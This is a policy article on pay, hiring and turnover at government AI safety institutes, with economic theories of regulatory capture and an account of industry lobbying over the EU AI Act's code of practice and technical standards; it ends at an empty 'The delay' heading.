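Permission to pay higher salaries is of little use without the budget for them. CAISI had about $15 million for 2026, including part of a loan from a government technology fund. IFP estimates that an employee with a salary of $195,200 costs about $350,000 once the agency's running costs are included. After IFP's allowances for other overheads, outside contracts and computing, $15 million would support only about 33 employees at that salary. If half of them cost twice as much, it would support about 22.

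The AI Office has less room to raise salaries. András Baneth, a consultant on EU staffing, told Transformer that the EU's rigid pay scales leave little flexibility to attract people from the private sector.

### Citizenship, contracts and slow hiring

The European Commission's current recruitment drive for its AI Office, for about 40 jobs in 2027, shows how much besides salary an applicant has to weigh. According to *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (European Commission, 2026), applicants must be EU citizens, know one official EU language thoroughly and have a satisfactory command of a second. They had to enter a general recruitment database and send in a separate form by 8 September 2026. Those selected must then pass a multiple-choice test and may have an interview, neither of which guarantees an offer.

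The first contract lasts one year and can be extended to a maximum of six years in total. The Commission can also postpone or cancel the recruitment, depending on the EU budget. An engineer who left a permanent job at a company for one of these posts would be guaranteed only one year of work.

Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute told Transformer that hiring took several months and that some applicants accepted other jobs in the meantime. Officials also feel pressure to balance the 27 nationalities, although Baneth doubted that any formal rule requires it. Siddhi Pal of Interface, a European technology think tank, said that few AI specialists are EU citizens, and that many of those prefer London, Paris or Amsterdam to Brussels, or leave for better pay in the United States.

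The EU AI Office was slow to fill its most senior scientific post, that of lead scientific adviser. In *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces* (2024), Petropoulos and Reddel wrote that a suitable candidate could earn a six- or seven-figure sum at a leading AI company. They also worried that the Commission would appoint someone from its own staff, where it was unlikely to find a leading AI scientist. Applications closed in December 2024, but the post was still empty in autumn 2025, as was the post of head of the safety unit. Pay probably reduced the number of candidates for both posts, but it does not explain why a selection took most of a year.

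Britain removed several of these obstacles. UK AISI can hire almost any nationality for technical jobs and sponsor their visas, according to UK AISI's *Careers*. Its red team leader, Xander Davies, is a 25-year-old American who went there after Harvard. Someone with only American citizenship could not apply to the AI Office. The institute also tests candidates on technical work instead of using the rigid interview format common in the civil service. It piloted "Class Approvals", which speed up hiring while keeping interviews and oversight, according to GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government*.

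British rules still hinder the institute. Peter Wallich, a former adviser there, told GovInsider that rigid promotion structures frustrate staff, and that well-meant practices such as hiding candidates' names can make it harder to spot unusual technical talent. Security clearance is slow and depends on residence. According to the institute's careers page, standard clearance usually requires at least two years of recent UK residence, but its August 2026 notice for a programme manager lists five. The highest level usually requires ten. The institute can often employ a newcomer from San Francisco without clearance, but that person cannot join classified discussions, where some of the most important findings end up.

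The salary ceiling doesn't seem to be the main reason the three units differ in size. UK AISI and CAISI have had nearly the same ceiling for ordinary staff, yet UK AISI is much larger. The UK government has put £360 million into it, while CAISI has had one-year budgets of $10 million to $15 million. The AI Office has a lower ceiling and lower tax, and its citizenship rule excludes most of the world's AI specialists regardless of salary.

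### Access to models and computing power

Researchers also care about what they can work on. UK AISI advertises pre-release access to several frontier models, ample computing power and freedom from commercial pressure. Few universities can offer that access or computing power, and few companies can offer freedom from commercial pressure.

This access depends on companies' goodwill, however. In September 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) covered reports that UK AISI would not get to test the two companies' new models. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit one. Even before that, the institute's researchers received no information about how companies trained their leading models. If companies continue to refuse, the institute will lose one of its best arguments for joining, and it would need to offer more money or something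 else to attract the same people.

### Why people accept the pay cut

Many of UK AISI's staff turned down or left multimillion-dollar packages, according to The Star, and some describe the job as a "tour of duty". Geoffrey Irving, who had led safety teams at OpenAI and DeepMind, joined in April 2024 and explained the decision in an essay, *Why I joined AISI*. Irving thought that safety research was advancing too slowly compared with AI itself, so governments needed to understand the risks and help companies coordinate. Few senior researchers were doing technical work close to policy, so Irving thought one more would make a bigger difference there than at a company. Irving also wrote that safety work inside companies speeds up AI development, and that it was a relief to leave that trade-off behind. The essay includes a joke that there are more important things than free lunch, but it does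 not discuss salary.

The pattern extends beyond Britain. The US institute hired Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, as its head of AI safety within months of its founding. The AI Office recruited one specialist from Google and another from UK AISI.

These examples come from people who accepted government jobs, and Irving's essay ends by inviting readers to apply. We can't learn from them how many people turned down a government job because of the pay, or never considered one. Measuring the effect of pay would require knowing what share of candidates refuse an offer, why, and whether that share falls when the offer rises.

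Still, a unit with a pay ceiling of £145,000 has recruited more than 100 technical staff, several of them from the leading companies. For a team of that size, funding and rules that allow quick hiring seem to have mattered more than matching company pay. The pay gap probably matters more when a government needs a particular person, such as an engineer who has recently run the training of a frontier model. Perhaps only a few hundred people have that experience. Their employers pay the most to keep them, and a sense of mission will persuade only some of them to leave.

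### How long they stay and where they go

The evidence on how long people stay comes from individual cases, which cannot give a turnover rate. Nitarshan Rajkumar, who helped create UK AISI, left the civil service in August 2024 (UKTN, 2024). The institute's careers page now lists Irving, who held the post for less than three years, as its former chief scientist and Yarin Gal as a former research director. The institute has also changed directors. Adam Beaumont, formerly chief AI officer at the intelligence agency GCHQ, replaced Oliver Ilott as interim director, according to Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*. Henry de Zoete, a government adviser who had helped set up the institute, took over as director in August 2026, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026).

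The people who stay can face psychological as well as financial strain. Several UK AISI employees have taken leave because of psychological distress linked to their work on AI risk, according to the Korean article *우리가 괴물을 만드는 건가* (이, 2026), which summarises a Financial Times report.

Not everyone who leaves goes to an AI company. Wallich moved to the Constellation Institute, an American non-profit that trains safety researchers. At least two AI Office employees moved to UK AISI in 2025, which hurt Brussels but kept their knowledge in public service. The best-known move to industry is by Matt Clifford, who designed much of Britain's AI strategy. He resigned as chair of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a public research funder, in September 2026 after an MP raised concerns about a conflict of interest with a new job at Anthropic, according to Times Higher Education's *Matt Clifford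 resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role* (2026).

A unit can work with staff who stay two or three years if it plans for the turnover, but replacing them takes time. If a scientist spends the first six months waiting for clearance and learning how government works, a two-year stay leaves eighteen months of full work, and the unit has to start looking for a successor well before the end.

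## How can a gap in expertise change a rule?

Companies have more lobbyists, money and technical staff than the governments that regulate them, but a larger staff does not change a rule by itself. Economists and political scientists have proposed several ways the gap could affect rules, and these imply different remedies. They developed most of these ideas for industries such as oil, trucking and banking.

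Much of this work is about *regulatory capture*, in which regulation serves the regulated industry at the public's expense because of the industry's influence. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) counts a policy as capture only if it goes against the public interest and industry influence caused it. A bad rule that officials wrote without any help from companies is therefore not capture, and neither is a good rule that companies asked for. *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, a 2013 collection of academic essays from the Tobin Project, describes a spectrum from no capture to complete capture.

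### Concentrated interests

Stigler (1971), in *The theory of economic regulation*, argued that industries usually acquire their own regulation, and that it works mainly for their benefit. One of his examples was the American quota on imported oil, which cost consumers at least $5 billion a year, or roughly $25 per American. That was too little for most people to study oil policy or change their vote. The quota was worth a great deal to the oil industry, so the industry learned the subject and lobbied.

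Elections do not correct this. Voters choose one representative for all issues every few years, so they have little reason to learn the details of any single policy. A representative who refuses favours to ten large industries gives each of them a reason to back a rival candidate, while the many people who gain a little from the refusal hardly notice. On this account, a gap in expertise is partly a result of unequal stakes, because people learn about a policy when they stand to gain from knowing about it.

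Stigler expected any industry with enough political power to try to keep out competitors. In the early 1930s, when trucks were taking business from the railways, Texas and Louisiana let trucks carry 14,000 pounds if they served only one railway station, and so did not compete with the trains, but only 7,000 pounds if they served two or more. Across the states, weight limits were looser where farmers had more trucks, where the average railway haul was too long for trucks to compete, and where the roads were better. Stigler's evidence on professions was weaker. When he tried to explain why some states licensed jobs such as barbering earlier than others, more than half of his estimates were statistically insignificant.

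The article became the standard reference on capture, although Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in it. Its prediction that companies will seek regulation to keep out competitors fits AI poorly so far. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that technology companies have rarely lobbied for legal barriers against rivals in recent decades. Most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed worried instead about weak rules or none, and only three talked about companies using AI policy against competitors. The argument about stakes still applies to weak rules, because a duty to test models costs a handful of companies a lot, while the protection it gives each member of the public is small and hard to see.

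### Help for legislators who already agree

Lobbyists spend most of their time with legislators who are already on their side. That is hard to explain if lobbying works by persuasion, because undecided legislators would be better targets, or by buying votes, because lobbyists already have these legislators' votes. The sums also look too low for vote buying. A study of farm groups' campaign contributions estimated that an extra $180 bought a vote during the debate on the 1985 farm bill, and an extra $130 on the 1990 bill.

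*Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (Hall and Deardorff, 2006) proposed that lobbyists mostly help their allies do more work. Members of Congress have to put in effort to influence a bill, but they have too little time and too few staff, and they care about several issues at once, some more than others. A lobbyist supplies policy analysis, political intelligence and labour on one of those issues, so the legislator can get more done on it.

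Suppose a senator's office has 60 hours this month to write two amendments, one on AI testing and one on rural hospitals. Each takes 40 hours, so the office can finish only one. If a lobbyist contributes 20 hours of drafting and research on the AI amendment, the office can finish both. Congress then has an AI amendment to vote on, even though the senator's views haven't changed.

The theory also explains why think tanks with no money for campaigns get meetings, since they can offer analysis. Such help should be more valuable for AI policy, because the work needs technical skills that most legislative offices lack. Both companies and safety groups can offer it, but businesses do most of the AI lobbying in Washington, so a legislator who leans towards industry can probably get more help than one who wants strict rules. Over many bills, that would affect which ideas become finished bills. Hall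 and Deardorff accept that lobbyists can change legislators' minds, but argue that the conditions for it are relatively uncommon.

### Complexity and dependence on industry

Unlike legislators, regulators have to establish facts before they can act. After the financial crisis of 2007, some American reformers wanted to break up the large banks, but opponents said this would restrict credit. The Dodd-Frank Act compromised by leaving the basic structure of the industry in place and giving regulators more power and capacity to watch it.

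That course works only if regulators can understand what they are watching. Nolan McCarty, a political scientist at Princeton, examines this problem in *Complexity, capacity, and capture*, a chapter of the Tobin Project volume. An agency can work out for itself what a rule would do in a simple field, but doing so in a complex one takes a lot of resources. An agency with little capacity therefore relies on the companies it regulates there, and its rules drift towards what those companies want, even without bribery.

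An agency that depends on industry's expertise can hire its own experts, or lawmakers can write rules that need less expertise to apply. In ProMarket, Mark Calabria of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, recommends simpler rules because special interests have the most influence when regulators need industry's help to understand an issue. A threshold based on computing power is an example of such a rule for AI.

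### What a regulator can learn from an interested expert

Officials know that companies have a stake in the rules, so they can discount what companies tell them. In 1982 the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel published a model of how much information an expert with a stake in a decision can still convey to the person making it.

Suppose the right strictness of a testing rule is a number between 0 (no testing) and 1 (the heaviest testing anyone has proposed), and every value is equally likely. Only the company knows the number. The regulator wants the rule to match it, but the company wants a rule 0.1 laxer, because it pays for the tests and would not bear all of the harm. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between the actual rule and the rule it wants, so one large error is worse than several small ones that add up to the same distance. The company can tell the regulator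 any number, and nobody can check whether it is true.

Without advice, the regulator's best choice is 0.5, in the middle. The average squared error is then 1/12, or about 0.083.

The company cannot improve on this by naming the exact number. If the regulator believed the number it was given, a company that knew the answer was 0.6 would say 0.5. The regulator would learn to add 0.1, the company would start saying 0.4, and soon the figure would mean nothing.

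A vaguer statement can survive. Suppose the company says only "below 0.5" or "above 0.5", and the regulator sets the rule in the middle of the range it hears, at 0.25 or 0.75. A company that knows the answer is 0.55 wants a rule of 0.45. That is closer to 0.25 than to 0.75, so the company will say "below", which is false. The statement is credible only if a company right at the boundary is indifferent between the two rules. If the boundary is c, the two rules are c/2 and (1 + c)/2, and the rule the company wants, c − 0.1, must lie halfway between them:

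c − 0.1 = (1 + 2c)/4, so c = 0.7.

With the boundary at 0.7, the regulator sets the rule at 0.35 or 0.85. A company whose number is below 0.7 prefers 0.35, and one whose number is above 0.7 prefers 0.85, so both tell the truth.

When the regulator sets the rule in the middle of a range, the average squared error is the range's width squared, divided by 12. The error is 0.041 for the lower range, which applies 70% of the time, and 0.0075 for the upper range, which applies 30% of the time, so the regulator's expected loss is about 0.031. Three ranges would reduce the loss further, but they don't fit between 0 and 1, because each range has to be 0.4 narrower than the one below it to keep the company honest.

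The further apart the two sides' aims are, the less the company can credibly say. The figures below assume the most informative statements possible.

| How much laxer the company wants the rule | What it can credibly say | Regulator's expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The exact number | 0 |
| 0.05 | Which of three ranges, divided at about 0.53 and 0.87 | 0.016 |
| 0.1 | Below or above 0.7 | 0.031 |
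| 0.2 | Below or above 0.9 | 0.061 |
| 0.25 or more | Nothing | 0.083 |

In this example, the regulator knows about the company's bias and corrects for it, so the average rule is 0.5, as it should be. But its information is imprecise, so individual rules can still be wrong. When the right number is 0.69, the regulator hears only "below 0.7" and sets a rule of 0.35, about half as strict as it should be. A real regulator would have to guess the size of the bias, and if it guessed too low, its rules would also be too lax on average.

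The company also loses from the imprecision. Its expected loss is 0.041, but it would be 0.01 if the regulator could measure the right number and set the rule there. Before it knows its test results, a company in this position should therefore want a regulator who can measure that number, though it may change its mind after seeing a bad result.

### Claims that a regulator can check

A regulator needs skilled staff to measure the right strictness for itself, but when it does, its loss is 0. Even if its own tests gave the answer only half the time, its expected loss in the example would fall from 0.031 to about 0.015.

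The regulator can also get the full answer from the company if it can check what the company shows it. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom published this result separately in 1981. Suppose the company may withhold its test records, but any it hands over must be genuine, because an inspector can check them and a fake would bring a heavy penalty. At first the regulator treats silence as no news and sets the rule at 0.5. Every company whose number is below 0.5 then gains by showing its records. So does every company above 0.7, because a rule of 0.5 is even further from the one it wants than the right rule is. Only companies between 0.5 and 0.7 stay silent, so the regulator now answers silence with a rule of 0.6. The silent companies are then those between 0.6 and 0.8, so the regulator moves to 0.7, and this continues until it answers silence with 1, the strictest rule. Every company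 with a lower number then discloses voluntarily.

A team of ten that can open a developer's test logs and rerun a sample of the tests may learn more than a hundred people who can only read what the developer submits. The team does not have to check everything, because companies will be careful as long as the chance of getting caught is high enough.

The result depends on conditions that AI regulation often fails to meet.

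- The regulator must know that the company has the information. A developer that never ran a test can say so truthfully, and if officials accept that answer, developers have a reason not to run the test.
- Someone on the regulator's side must understand the records well enough to spot a weak test as well as a fake one.
- The regulator must be able to respond to silence with a stricter rule.

UK AISI has the skill but no power to respond to silence, while the EU AI Office has the power but few technical staff.

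### Status and familiarity

Even a regulator who can check claims has to decide which ones need checking. James Kwak, a law professor, argued in the Tobin Project volume that financial regulators before the 2008 crisis were too ready to trust the banks. Kwak called this *cultural capture* and attributed it to officials' tendency to favour the views of people they see as part of their own group, people of higher status, and people they know socially. An official influenced in this way honestly believes that the industry is right, so disclosure rules for lobbyists would not reveal the influence.

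The interviews by Wei and colleagues suggest that status matters most in AI. Seven interviewees raised it, describing company executives who dismiss outside experts as old and out of date, and politicians who like to be close to a famous chief executive. None suggested that regulators identify with the AI industry as they did with finance. Many interviewees thought that targeted measures against cultural capture would not work. Kwak suggested that agencies appoint internal devil's advocates to argue against the prevailing view.

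### How companies try to influence AI policy

Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews of 40 to 60 minutes each in January and February 2024. Two were with current or former congressional staff, five with academics and researchers, and ten with people from think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation, including four in Britain and the EU. None worked for a company that develops general-purpose AI. The interviewer showed them a table of ways industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI.

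| Way of influencing policy | Interviews, out of 17 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | 15 | Arguing that regulation would lose the race with China |
| Direct advocacy | 13 | Private meetings, dinners and briefings |
| Influence through academia | 10 | Funding laboratories, or lending computing power |
| Managing information | 9 | Withholding details of training data |
| Status | 7 | Presenting engineers in industry as the only real experts |
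| Influence through the media | 7 | Paying for sponsored articles |
| Donations and gifts | 4 | Funding candidates who oppose regulation |
| Overloading officials with information | 1 | Sending many comments on a draft framework |
| Obstructing procedures | 1 | Slowing the work of standards committees |

Agenda-setting decides which questions a rule will address, so it comes before the bargaining in the Crawford and Sobel model. One interviewee who had worked for Congress said that companies like to argue about technical details, where their knowledge gives them the advantage. Another interviewee thought that a debate in technical terms shuts out civil society groups with a stake in the result.

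Most of the interviewees did not think industry had already captured American policy on general-purpose AI. They also disagreed about what the public interest is, which anyone has to define before calling a policy captured. They named 14 goals for regulation, and preventing harm was the only one that came up in more than half of the interviews.

The counts show which kinds of influence informed people noticed, not whether the influence worked. The researchers chose people they could identify and reach, so the sample is not random, and seeing the table may have prompted some answers. The researchers asked only about harmful influence, and they finished before the EU or any American state had begun to enforce rules on general-purpose AI, when there was little enforcement to influence.

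A larger study gives similar results. Researchers at Edinburgh and three other universities searched news coverage of major AI events for 27 known patterns of corporate influence and found 249 instances, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight*. Shaping the public debate was among the most common patterns, and the most frequent justification was that regulation stifles innovation. News reports are a biased source because they cover summit speeches but usually not private meetings.

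Public comments on proposed American rules are a more direct record of what companies tell officials. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,664 comments submitted to federal agencies on 40 AI proposals and requests for information. Among comments of equal length, those from universities and civil society groups cited more than twice as many sources as those from businesses. Businesses mostly cited websites. These findings run against one theory of capture, which predicts that industry will overwhelm officials with technical evidence.

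This is evidence against overload through public comments, but companies may still have much to tell regulators. Their most valuable knowledge is unpublished, so they could not cite it, but they can present it in a private meeting. The researchers did not measure whether the citations changed any rule.

### The case for listening to industry

In the worked example, advice from a biased company cuts the regulator's expected loss by more than 60%, from 0.083 to 0.031. Wei and colleagues also stress that some industry participation is desirable, particularly when it gives regulators technical knowledge they lack. A company that says a threshold will be out of date in a year, or that a required test does not work, may be serving its own interests and still be right. Shapiro (2012) reasonably suggests in *The Complexity of Regulatory Capture* that adopting one policy industry favours does not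 prove capture, but that an agency that consistently adopts industry's proposals on health, safety and the environment should have to explain why.

Zhang (2025), in *Nirvana AI Governance*, adds that critics often show that companies fail and then assume that government would do better. Officials may lack the expertise and speed to do so, and anyone who proposes licences or audits should compare real officials with real companies. The worked example supports this point. If the regulator let the company write the rule, the rule would always be 0.1 too lax, for a loss of 0.01, which is a third of the loss from taking the company's advice sceptically. The regulator would do better to ignore the company and choose 0.5 only if the company wanted a rule more than about 0.29 laxer than the right one.

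The calculation treats a rule that is too lax as no worse than one that is too strict by the same amount. That is a poor assumption for a danger such as help with making a pathogen, where a lax rule could lead to many deaths. The calculation also assumes that the company's bias stays small, even when a valuable product is waiting for release. Zhang says that self-regulation works best where ordinary users can see the improvement, but they can't see most safety measures of this kind. A regulator with its own measurements does better than either arrangement, so the government's lack of expertise is a reason to build that expertise as well as a reason for caution.

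Companies also disagree with one another, as Anthropic and OpenAI did in Illinois. A company may help an official by pointing out a flaw in a rival's argument that the official could not have found. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* notes that schools, hospitals, banks, lawyers and media companies may also try to sway an AI regulator, so AI companies would face organised opponents. Rivalry helps officials less when companies have the same interest. All frontier developers save money if a law drops a testing duty, so none has much reason to explain why the duty was worth keeping.

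Civil society groups that focus on safety have interests too. Their influence depends on policymakers taking AI risk seriously, and so do their grants, many of which come from the same few donors. They also promote their own research. Tran and colleagues found that 38 organisations accounted for more than half of commenters' citations of their own work, and that 13 of these were civil society groups and 10 were businesses.

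In the worked example, an adviser who wanted the rule 0.1 stricter than it should be would face the same problem as the company. It could credibly say only "below 0.3" or "above 0.3", and the regulator's expected loss would again be about 0.031. If the regulator heard both the company and this adviser, they could together credibly place the right answer in one of three ranges, divided at 0.2 and 0.8, and the expected loss would fall to about 0.019. This works only if the adviser also knows the right answer, and outside groups seldom have access to the test results they would need to know it.

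## Did the gap shape Europe's AI rules?

The AI Act left much of its detail to documents that others would write later. Companies and campaign groups fought over two of these, the code of practice for general-purpose AI models and the technical standards for high-risk systems. They then fought over the Digital Omnibus, which postponed the high-risk duties before they took effect. In each case, campaigners say companies used their greater resources to weaken the rules.

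To prove that the gap shaped the rules, we would need to know what they would have been if officials and civil society had had as many specialists as the companies, which nobody can observe. But we can compare what each side asked for with what changed, and look for other explanations, such as a government that already agreed with the companies.

### The code of practice for general-purpose models

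The European Commission appointed 13 independent experts to draft the code, including Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. The experts began work in September 2024, in four working groups. About 1,000 organisations and individuals expressed interest in taking part, and nearly 400 organisations were approved, according to *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl.

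Model providers had their own workshops with the chairs of the working groups. Fifteen American companies, including Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic, made up nearly half of the reported list of invited providers. The other 350 or so organisations could attend only the working group meetings and plenaries. They submitted questions beforehand through an online tool and voted on one another's questions. The AI Office normally considered the ten most popular. Unless they had a speaking slot, they could respond during a meeting only with emojis.

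Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesperson, denied any "structural favouring" and said that all participants had used the same channels (Kroet, 2025, *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*). His second claim is hard to reconcile with the separate workshops. But there were good reasons to hold the workshops separately, since the providers knew how their models worked and would have to carry out the duties. The AI Act did not require the Commission to include civil society, and Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain described the arrangement as a possible compromise.

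The secrecy of the workshops did more harm than the workshops themselves. Sources told the investigators that other participants never received the minutes, although the organisers had promised to share them. Companies could therefore make technical claims to the chairs that no outside expert had a chance to check.

Civil society groups also struggled to keep up. Many relied on one or two people to follow the whole process. The third draft arrived nearly a month late and without notice, with a short deadline for comments. The groups did not get their own workshop until after that draft, when officials told them that only minor changes were still possible. Google, by contrast, complained to the Commission in January 2025 that other participants heavily outweighed model developers. Those participants did outnumber developers, but they had less access to the people writing the text.

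#### What changed between the drafts

The second draft separated "systemic" risks, which providers had to assess and reduce, from additional risks, which they only had to consider. Google and Microsoft both sent papers to member governments arguing that large-scale illegal discrimination belonged with the additional risks. The papers used identical wording, so the companies had either coordinated or copied from the same source. The third draft, published in March 2025, moved discrimination to the additional risks.

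The companies had a legal argument for this. The AI Act defines a systemic risk as one specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced models, and a weak model can discriminate as easily as a strong one. But the definition also covers effects on fundamental rights. In March 2025, eight current and former MEPs, including some who had helped to shape the Act, protested to the Commission that the drafters were "completely reinterpreting and narrowing a legal text" that Parliament and the member governments had agreed (ANSA, 2025).

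The final code, published in July 2025, names four systemic risks that signatories must always assess:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- loss of human control over a model
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of people

Discrimination is not on the list, but signatories must consider risks to fundamental rights when they look for other systemic risks.

Companies fought hardest over copyright. The second draft would have made them carry out "due diligence" on the copyright status of data they obtained from others. Google and Microsoft objected that this reversed the burden of proof, because they would have to show that they had complied. The third draft changed the duty to "reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information". Writers' groups failed to get a list of every work that a company had used in training, which they wanted because an author cannot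 otherwise tell whether to complain.

According to Pulse-Z, a coalition of safety researchers that included the computer scientist Stuart Russell asked the code's drafters to make independent checks mandatory, allow more time to examine risky systems before release, and set levels of risk above which a model would be too dangerous. Companies resisted outside evaluation, though less than they resisted the copyright rules. The final code requires signatories to have independent evaluators test models with systemic risk, unless the model is at least as safe as one already assessed or the provider searched early and found no qualified evaluator.

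This was most of what the coalition had asked for on independent checks, but it does not prove that the letter worked. Bengio and other experts on the drafting team had long worked on AI safety and may have wanted outside testing anyway. Likewise, changes that companies asked for may not have been made because they asked.

After the code of practice came out, the Italian MEP Brando Benifei, one of the Act's lead negotiators, said that he and his allies had secured important provisions on fundamental rights and copyright, and that providers had won important concessions, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the code, but Meta did not. Google's Kent Walker warned that the code risked slowing European AI even as the company committed to signing. Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025)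 quotes both Walker and Meta's objections.

#### How much was due to capacity

The companies' main source of influence was probably their freedom to refuse to sign. In *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) argued that some people in the EU were judging the code by whether the big American companies would sign it, which let the companies use refusal as a threat. They also wrote that a few leading American companies had private meetings near the end of the drafting and saw the latest version before anyone else. Nemitz was a director at the Commission until 2025, and Oueslati works at The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit. Both know the process well, but they support a strict code and theirs is an opinion article.

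A company's refusal to sign the code would have been a threat however many experts civil society had sent, but the Commission's technical capacity still mattered indirectly. Nemitz and Oueslati point out that the Commission could give the code legal force without the companies' signatures, and that a company that does not sign must show another, equally effective way of complying with the Act. The Commission needs officials who can defend the code's technical requirements in the first case and judge the company's alternative in the second. An AI Office with more of these officials would have had less reason to fear a refusal.

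The AI Office also hired three outside organisations to help run the process. They prepared meetings and, according to insiders, reviewed or summarised some of the written comments. One of them, the consultancy Wavestone, had won a partner award from Microsoft. Another, the Centre for European Policy Studies, counted the largest American technology companies among its paying members. In June 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl complained about conflicts of interest to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, told the two groups that such ties are not automatically a conflict of interest. There is no evidence that the contractors changed any wording.

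Political pressure could also explain some of the concessions. The US government wrote to the Commission in April 2025 to oppose the code, and the Commission was already promising to cut red tape. EPRS, the European Parliament's research service, noted in a 2025 briefing that the code had to clarify a law from an earlier period while the EU's priorities were moving towards competitiveness.

There is good evidence that companies had better access and more people to use it, but weaker evidence that this caused particular changes. The discrimination clause is the best-documented case, because the request came before the change and matched it. However, the companies' reading of the Act was also defensible.

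As a safety rule, the code does well on the first of the five criteria because the four risks it names are serious and models could plausibly cause them. It is also easier to update than a statute, and the cost falls on companies that can afford it. It is weakest on measurement because signatories mostly choose and justify their own methods. Moving discrimination out of the mandatory list narrowed the code but probably did little to weaken its protection against catastrophic misuse.

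### Technical standards for high-risk systems

A harmonised standard is a technical document that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. If the Commission approves it and publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows the standard is presumed to comply with the legal duties it covers. Companies can prove compliance in other ways, but following the standard is usually easiest.

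SOMO traces the choice of this method to an expert group that the Commission set up in 2018, in which 37 of the 56 members represented the technology industry. But the EU has left the technical details of its product safety laws to standards since 1985, so the Commission might well have chosen the same method without the group's advice. The AI Act was unusual because its standards also have to protect fundamental rights. Engineers can measure whether a toy is flammable, but deciding how much risk to someone's rights is "acceptable" is partly a legal and moral judgement.

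#### Who sits on the committee

JTC 21, the committee that writes these standards, does not publish its members' names. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025) identified 143 members, mostly by searching LinkedIn.

| Affiliation | People | Share of the 143 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Universities and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
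| Everyone else | 29 | 20% |

Corporate Europe Observatory combines the first two groups to report that 55% of the members represent companies or consultancies. More than half of the corporate members came from European companies and nearly a quarter from American ones. Microsoft and IBM each had four current employees among the members, while most European companies had one.

In a January 2025 response to Corporate Europe Observatory, the European Commission accepted that industry had the majority and called this a "functional feature" of highly technical standards. Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, who opened an inquiry in September 2025. But the Commission then told the Ombudsman that civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. It based this on a questionnaire that a task group on inclusiveness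 had sent to members in March 2025. The results are on a platform that the public cannot see.

The two counts may be compatible. Corporate Europe Observatory groups consultants with companies because consultants do not have to say who is paying them, but some may have described themselves as independent in the questionnaire. If seven of the 24 did, and we treat "everyone else" as outside industry, Corporate Europe Observatory's list would also show a majority outside industry.

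The list is also incomplete. The Commission said that more than 200 experts had registered. If exactly 200 registered, 57 are missing from the list. Depending on where those 57 work, the share from companies and consultancies could be anywhere from 39% to 68%, so neither side's figures show who has the majority.

#### Votes, fees and time

Membership counts also don't show how the committee makes decisions. National delegations vote on draft standards, and each takes its position from a national committee. A company with offices in several countries can join several of these committees. One unnamed expert described people from seven countries who voiced very similar opinions and turned out to have the same line manager. Industry supplied more than half of the members of the British, French and Dutch committees, and only two of the 89 British members came from civil society.

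Few members of standards committees write the standards. An officer on one national committee estimated that about twenty people follow the work and at most five do the writing. An organisation that can pay someone to be one of those five has more influence than the membership figures suggest. *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* (2025) found that large multinationals, which have teams of experienced standards experts, account for most of the participation, while small firms, academics and non-governmental organisations struggle to keep up.

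Serving on standards committees takes money as well as time. Members usually pay a fee to their national standards body and cover their own travel and hotels. One participant from a non-profit said it took nine months to get access to the documents. Much of the work starts from international standards, so a group that wants to influence the text early may have to join a second set of committees, which doubles the cost.

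The EU pays four organisations to represent small businesses, consumers, workers and the environment in standards work. Together they receive an average of about €4.2 million a year, which covers all subjects, not just AI. None of the four has a vote, but Small Business Standards chairs the working group responsible for risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. The European Trade Union Confederation leads the task group on inclusiveness, and the consumer organisation ANEC has experts in every working group.

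#### The dispute over ISO/IEC 42001

The clearest test of corporate influence was an argument over quality management, meaning the procedures a company uses to keep its AI systems compliant. Large technology companies wanted to adopt an international standard, ISO/IEC 42001. A Microsoft employee had edited that standard and was also JTC 21's editor for quality management. If JTC 21 had adopted it, companies that already followed it would have had little new to do.

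Opponents objected that the standard covers how an organisation manages itself, while the AI Act regulates products. The standard also defines risk as risk to the organisation, so a company could weigh harm to someone's rights against its own opportunities and profit.

The companies lost, and the committee agreed to go through the standard line by line and depart from it wherever the Act required something different. The Commission ruled that ISO/IEC 42001 was unsuitable for this part of the Act because its concept of risk and overall aim differed from the Act's. By October 2025 a European replacement had reached public enquiry, the stage at which anyone can comment on a draft, according to *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (2026).

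Independent experts and civil society members who argued for a separate European standard got most of what they wanted, though they were outnumbered. The Commission's power to reject a standard probably helped them most. The Commission also had people who could explain its reasons for rejecting one. Seven officials follow the committee as observers, and in February 2025 about a dozen reviewed every draft. A small technical staff can therefore have a lot of influence when its approval is required.

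#### The delay

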